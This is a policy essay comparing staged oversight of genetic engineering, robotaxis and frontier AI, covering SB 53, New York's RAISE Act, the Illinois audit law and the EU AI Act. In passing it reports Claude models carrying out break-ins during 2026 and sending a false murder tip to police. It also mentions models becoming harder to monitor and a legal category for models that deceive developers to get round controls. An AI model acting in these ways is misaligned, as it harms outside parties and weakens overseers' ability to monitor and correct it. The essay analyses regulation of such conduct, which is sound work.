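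### Relaxing the guidelines, and who had to follow them

NIH relaxed the rules as evidence came in. At a workshop in 1977, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever DNA it carried. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli*, inside a P4 laboratory, and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH exempted many experiments at the start of 1979 and lowered the requirements for most others over the next few years.

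The danger was therefore probably small from the start, so we cannot credit the guidelines with preventing a disaster. But nobody knew that in 1976, and the strict early rules let researchers find out at little risk.

The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, and other federal agencies applied them to research they funded. The main penalty was the loss of funding. Private companies could follow them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have covered everyone, but it passed none of them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, paused the riskier work for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The city then made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in Cambridge, including those run by companies.

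### California's permits and the Cruise collision

China opened its roads to self-driving cars largely city by city, whereas California approves individual companies. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing with nobody at the wheel, and commercial use, which it calls deployment. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

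In August 2023 the commission authorised two companies to run driverless cars in San Francisco, as KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* recounts. They were Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before allowing an expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

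On the evening of 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The pedestrian landed in front of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over them before stopping. The car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video officials saw ended at the first stop, and that Cruise did not disclose the second movement. The DMV learned about it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, because it considered the cars unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023),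 Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the order sent it back to the first stage. A recall notice filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, records that Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the briefings on 3 October. Staff intended to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but in three meetings poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm could not establish which video the DMV saw. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had deliberately misled them.

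There are reasons to doubt the last finding. The law firm did not interview the regulators, and its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but covers none of General Motors' own (Smith, 2024). Cruise later agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

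### The rules of 2026 and Waymo's freeway ban

Under rules California adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). For heavy vehicles, each minimum is 500,000 miles. These minimums are low, since Cruise had driven over five million miles before the San Francisco collision, the first in which one of its cars injured a pedestrian.

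The company must also submit a safety case that covers at least 14 subjects. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the DMV will judge the substance of the case and may bring in outside experts. NHTSA, by contrast, only encourages companies to publish safety self-assessments, and does not approve or comment on them. The DMV can grant a deployment permit only if it finds that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define.

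Self-driving cars, like frontier models, have no single accepted safety standard. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* acknowledges this, so each company must explain which standards and methods it used. It must also describe how its evidence supports its safety case, but it doesn't have to submit all of that evidence. This keeps the paperwork manageable but lets the company choose much of what the DMV reads.

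The DMV also stopped collecting reports of every time a test driver took over from the car. Drivers often took over as a precaution, so the figures were a poor measure of safety, and a company that wanted good figures had a reason to discourage drivers from being cautious. Companies now report failures of the driving system instead.

Two other rule changes make the stages more flexible. A company that makes any of seven kinds of change, such as raising the level of automation, needs a modified permit, which requires more test miles and documents. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or use in bad weather without suspending the permit.

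Waymo faced such a restriction within months. In May its cars drove into construction zones on freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo paused its freeway rides, filed a recall and resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

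From 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that restrictions and repairs after the May incidents had not solved the problem. The order covers both driverless testing and deployment (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) adds that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that Waymo will keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. Waymo's freeway driving has therefore gone back to the first stage, while its service on ordinary streets continues. Deciding when to let it return is harder, because the repairs that preceded its return to the freeways earlier in the year evidently did not work well enough.

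### What carries over to frontier models

| | What opens the next stage | Who supplies the evidence | Can a regulator go back a stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Good trial results, then FDA approval | The company, mostly from trials it pays for | Yes, but withdrawing a drug can take years |
| Genetic engineering under the NIH guidelines | Committee approval of the containment | Researchers, including NIH's own | Yes, for work with federal funding |
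| Self-driving cars in California | Test miles, a safety case and a new permit | The company, though police and bystanders see some failures | Yes, within days and for part of a service |
| Frontier models | Usually the developer's own decision | The developer, with some outside assessors | Sometimes, if the developer still controls the weights |

A frontier model resembles a drug with accelerated approval because its safety tests also rely on surrogate measures. A developer measures how often the model refuses dangerous requests and hopes this predicts how rarely it will help someone do harm. A condition for releasing a model on such evidence, based on the 2022 powers, could be that a study of its real use is already running, with fixed reporting dates and a quick route to withdrawal. Unlike a drug, however, a frontier model does not stay the same for decades, and the people it harms are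 not mainly its users.

The NIH guidelines offer the closest parallel for testing and internal use. An isolated test environment is like a P3 or P4 laboratory. Safety training is more like a weakened strain, since the protection goes wherever the model goes. It protects less well, though, because retraining can remove it once the weights are public, whereas Curtiss's bacteria could not easily regain what they had lost. NIH could also relax its rules safely because researchers went on using the bacteria it had studied. Evidence that one model is harmless is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor. NIH's power also came mainly from funding, but frontier developers raise their own money, much like the companies that the guidelines did not bind.

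In daily operation, a frontier model is most like a robotaxi fleet. The company runs the software, keeps the records, and can change or stop the service at short notice. California's list of changes that require a modified permit would suit a product that developers update so often. A partial restriction like Waymo's would also be less disruptive than the US order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. For example, a regulator might bar a model from working unsupervised on live networks but allow its other uses. That restriction would be harder to enforce than a freeway ban, because a car's software can detect a freeway far more reliably than a filter can distinguish an attack from a security test.

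Cruise did not tell the DMV about the dragging, but the collision happened on a public street, and the DMV heard about the dragging from another agency. Most of the evidence of an AI developer's failures is in the developer's logs, so a regulator that relied on the company's briefings would be less likely to catch an omission.

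## Frontier AI laws judged as revisable rules

Several governments now require frontier developers to disclose part of the evidence in their records. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

All four laws will probably need changes soon. Lawmakers wrote them before the public knew about the break-ins of 2026, and leading developers release new models every few months. A law is ready for change if it requires a review and the collection of evidence for it, and names who must act on the review.

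### What the three state laws require

SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 training operations and places its heavier duties only on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same two thresholds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as closely following the other two laws.

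| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who deal with critical risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No separate section | Protection and confidential channels |
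| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Higher for repeat violations |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |

All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, but they leave most of its content to the developer. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment, require any particular test, or forbid the release of a model that fails one. However, large developers must comply with whatever framework they publish. Releasing a model above a certain threshold would therefore break the law if the company had promised not to, but not if it had promised only to weigh the risks. This makes firm promises more reliable, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to make vaguer ones.

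The fines are small for companies of this size. In the earlier example, a developer gained $50 million by releasing a model a month early, so it would still come out ahead after paying California's maximum fine 49 times. A public lawsuit by the state's Attorney General would probably worry the developer more than the fines.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The full text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

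- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

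Claude's four break-ins in 2026 did not kill or injure anyone, and they caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth category could apply, and Claude would have had to deceive Anthropic to meet it. The break-ins and the false murder tip therefore seem to fall outside the duty to report. New York's definition is almost the same.

New York's deadline is harder to put off than California's. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A company that sees strong signs of an incident in its logs can't wait three weeks for its investigators to finish before reporting it. But neither state requires companies to search their logs, and failure to search them was the main cause of delay in 2026.

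Staff could fill some of this gap. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a substantial danger to the public. The protection covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the term "covered employee" includes only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and a dangerous release can be legal.

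None of the ten section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions whistleblowers. Illinois places stronger duties on companies to handle internal reports than California does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the law's framework requirements. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor must get everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer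 must publish a "high-level summary" of the result within 30 days of receiving it.

An audit of this kind could have caught some of the problems of 2026, such as test machines wrongly connected to the internet, if the company's framework covered them. But a company that follows a weak framework would probably pass. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and AI evaluation mostly lacks the kind of standards that accountants use.

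### "Trust but verify"

Supporters of these laws call the approach "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom requested that report after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench bad policies and acting too late can leave people unprotected. Developers have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices. In return, they disclose the evidence behind those practices, which public bodies check and use to write better rules.

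Suppose a developer reports that its filters block 99% of requests for help with a pathogen. Trusting the developer means letting it choose the filter and the test. Somebody else could verify the figure only by examining the requests that got through or trying new ones.

SB 53 relies far more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. A large developer must disclose how much it involved outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum. The Attorney General can sue over a materially false statement, but first has to find out that it was false. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) shows that an earlier draft required independent audits and let the Attorney General update the rules. Legislators dropped both provisions and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, replaced the power to update the rules with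 recommendations to the legislature.

Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step, and they find three gaps. California needs more people and organisations able to assess models, and it needs enough information about serious incidents. It also has to deal with the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the work of developing better AI. The gap in incident information is the most awkward for their argument, because the main reason for starting with a light law is that it will produce evidence. (Two of the writers have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the subject. One is now at Anthropic and the other at the California office that receives incident reports.)

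The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a good reason not to prescribe test methods, but it doesn't justify leaving out audits.

### California's first revision

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January each year. The state must also produce yearly summaries of the incident reports and whistleblower reports it has reviewed. But the legislature does not have to respond to the review or the summaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that wants stricter rules, complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "lacks updateability".

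The review also leaves out "critical safety incident", the definition that worked worst in 2026. Because the term is not on the department's list, the department could do everything required of it without asking whether developers should report break-ins. The yearly summary of incidents has the same weakness, because it may omit events that developers did not have to report.

California's first serious revision therefore began outside the statute. On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave the state's Government Operations Agency 59 days to recommend changes. The agency had to consider placing auditors inside developers' offices, verifying developers' published reports and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. It also had to propose a definition of reportable incidents that would cover the recent ones. The order was better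 designed for planned adaptation than the law it was meant to improve, because it specified the problem, who was responsible for addressing it and the deadline.

The state published the results on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main proposals. The state would set baseline standards itself, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to shut a model down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to develop its own successors.

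California legislators introduced several bills on 7 December, the first day of the new session. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that one would station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines two of the bills in detail. AB 1 builds on SB 53. SB 27 goes much further. It would limit the computing power that developers can use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and make developers wait before using a new model for such research. Officials would adjust the limits over time. Mowshowitz endorses both bills but would not have supported one like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly.

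Even a quick political response is slow to take effect as law. California's bills usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, about 17 months after the break-ins became public.

Two other laws, which Newsom signed in September 2026, prepare for outside checks without requiring any. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organisations. A developer that uses one can cite the result if someone later sues over harm, though the result does not settle the case. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Newsom's order sets deadlines in May and December 2027 for officials to take the next steps on the two schemes.

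### EU duties for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act deals mostly with uses of AI, which the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sorts into four levels of risk. Separate duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level because of its capabilities. A powerful model trained with too little computing power to fall under SB 53 may therefore still be subject to the EU's strictest rules.

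Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this. The code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign it have to show that they comply in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

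The code's safety chapter requires more than the American laws do. Signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model before release, and they normally have to involve independent outside evaluators. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so a signatory might have to report a breach to the AI Office that it would not have to report to California.

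Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that by late November the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI for further information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies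 as soon as that month.

The Commission may lack the legal power to punish these incidents. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the incidents fall under the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system's intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these models to reach real companies. A better reply is that Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That wording would make little sense if a company could ignore everything it did before release. A defender of the exemption could answer that the duty begins only when the model goes on the market, and then also covers how the company developed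 it.

This dispute does not arise for some incidents because the model was already on sale. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been available for months when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, although one false tip in the United States falls well short of a systemic risk to Europe. No court has yet ruled on the exemption. If the lawyers are right, the EU has strong powers over released models but very weak powers over the tests in which the worst known incidents occurred.

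Uuk, whose newsletter is published by a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations and several politicians and researchers. The signatories want the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Building this capacity seems more urgent, since the Commission can hardly fine a company for a false claim it cannot check.

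### Revision cycles and model releases

| Law | Commitment to review | Evidence for it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yearly, for three definitions | Incident and whistleblower reports | A department must recommend, but the legislature can ignore it |
| New York | Reports from January 2028, with any recommended updates | Incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use | A state office must report, and can add some duties itself |
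| Illinois | Yearly audits, which check companies and not the law | Audit and incident reports | Developers must arrange audits, but changing the law is up to the legislature |
| EU | Full evaluation by August 2029, then every four years | Incident reports, model reports and the Commission's own evaluations | The Commission must evaluate, and can change the computing threshold itself |

New York comes closest to passing the test. Its new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, receives the evidence, reports on it and can write regulations that require further reporting or publication. The state has also revised the law quickly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and that she had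 negotiated and signed a new version by the end of March. One weakness is that the same office assesses the evidence and decides on the regulations. McCray and colleagues found that all five successful American programmes separated those jobs.

These review cycles are all much longer than the time between model releases. Anthropic released four Mythos models between 7 April and 9 November 2026, about ten weeks apart on average. At that rate, about five models would appear between California's yearly reviews and about 20 between the EU's full evaluations.

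Suppose someone discovers in February 2027 that one of SB 53's definitions no longer works. The department recommends a change by January 2028, the legislature passes it that year, and it takes effect in January 2029. The faulty definition therefore stays in force for 23 months after the discovery, or about ten model releases.

Counting models exaggerates the problem, however, because some releases are modest improvements and not every rule goes out of date with a new model. It matters most who can change the thresholds, incident definitions and test methods. The Commission can adjust its computing threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, and the AI Office can organise a revision of the code. California put its thresholds and definitions in the statute, where only legislators can change them.

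### Federal proposals and the three-year bar on state laws

Congress may replace much of this state legislation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require large developers to publish frameworks much like those California requires, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but they could still regulate how people use them.

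A document from Trahan's office describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized". The federal government would take over standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection, but state attorneys general could still enforce them. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bar on state laws a "generational mistake". Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft had not become a formal bill as of early December and that it could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

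A single national standard would spare developers from following three slightly different laws, and its audits would cover the whole country. But it would also prevent revision by the states, where revision has worked best so far. California went from an executive order to new bills in less than three months, while six months passed without anyone introducing the federal draft. If the federal law defined an incident too narrowly, no state could correct the definition for three years, during which Anthropic would release about 15 models at its recent rate.

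The ban's three-year sunset clause gives some protection against deadlock. If Congress could not agree on what to do next, the states would get their powers back.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have discussed a stronger bill, according to a September Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. This bill, too, would override state AI laws.

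The negotiators had not yet published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. If the tests were good, the power to block a release would create a consequence for models that fail them, which SB 53 lacks.

### The call for mandatory testing

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests before the release of frontier models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore among the signatories. The signatories want qualified outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and bring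 states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the signatories cannot directly control most frontier developers, although the EU can set conditions for selling models in its large market. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections will make a global agreement easier.

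Britain's absence is notable because it runs the AI Security Institute. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said that Britain wants to broker a global agreement during its G20 presidency. A reasonable argument for keeping the institute's tests voluntary is that developers may share more with a partner than with an enforcer. But developers can skip voluntary tests, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

Mandatory testing also needs enough competent testers. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. A law that took effect before there were enough good evaluators might delay harmless models or lead to rushed certifications.

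A government could start by requiring tests only for the few most capable models and extend the requirement to more models as evaluators gained experience. It would also have to decide in advance what happens after a bad result.
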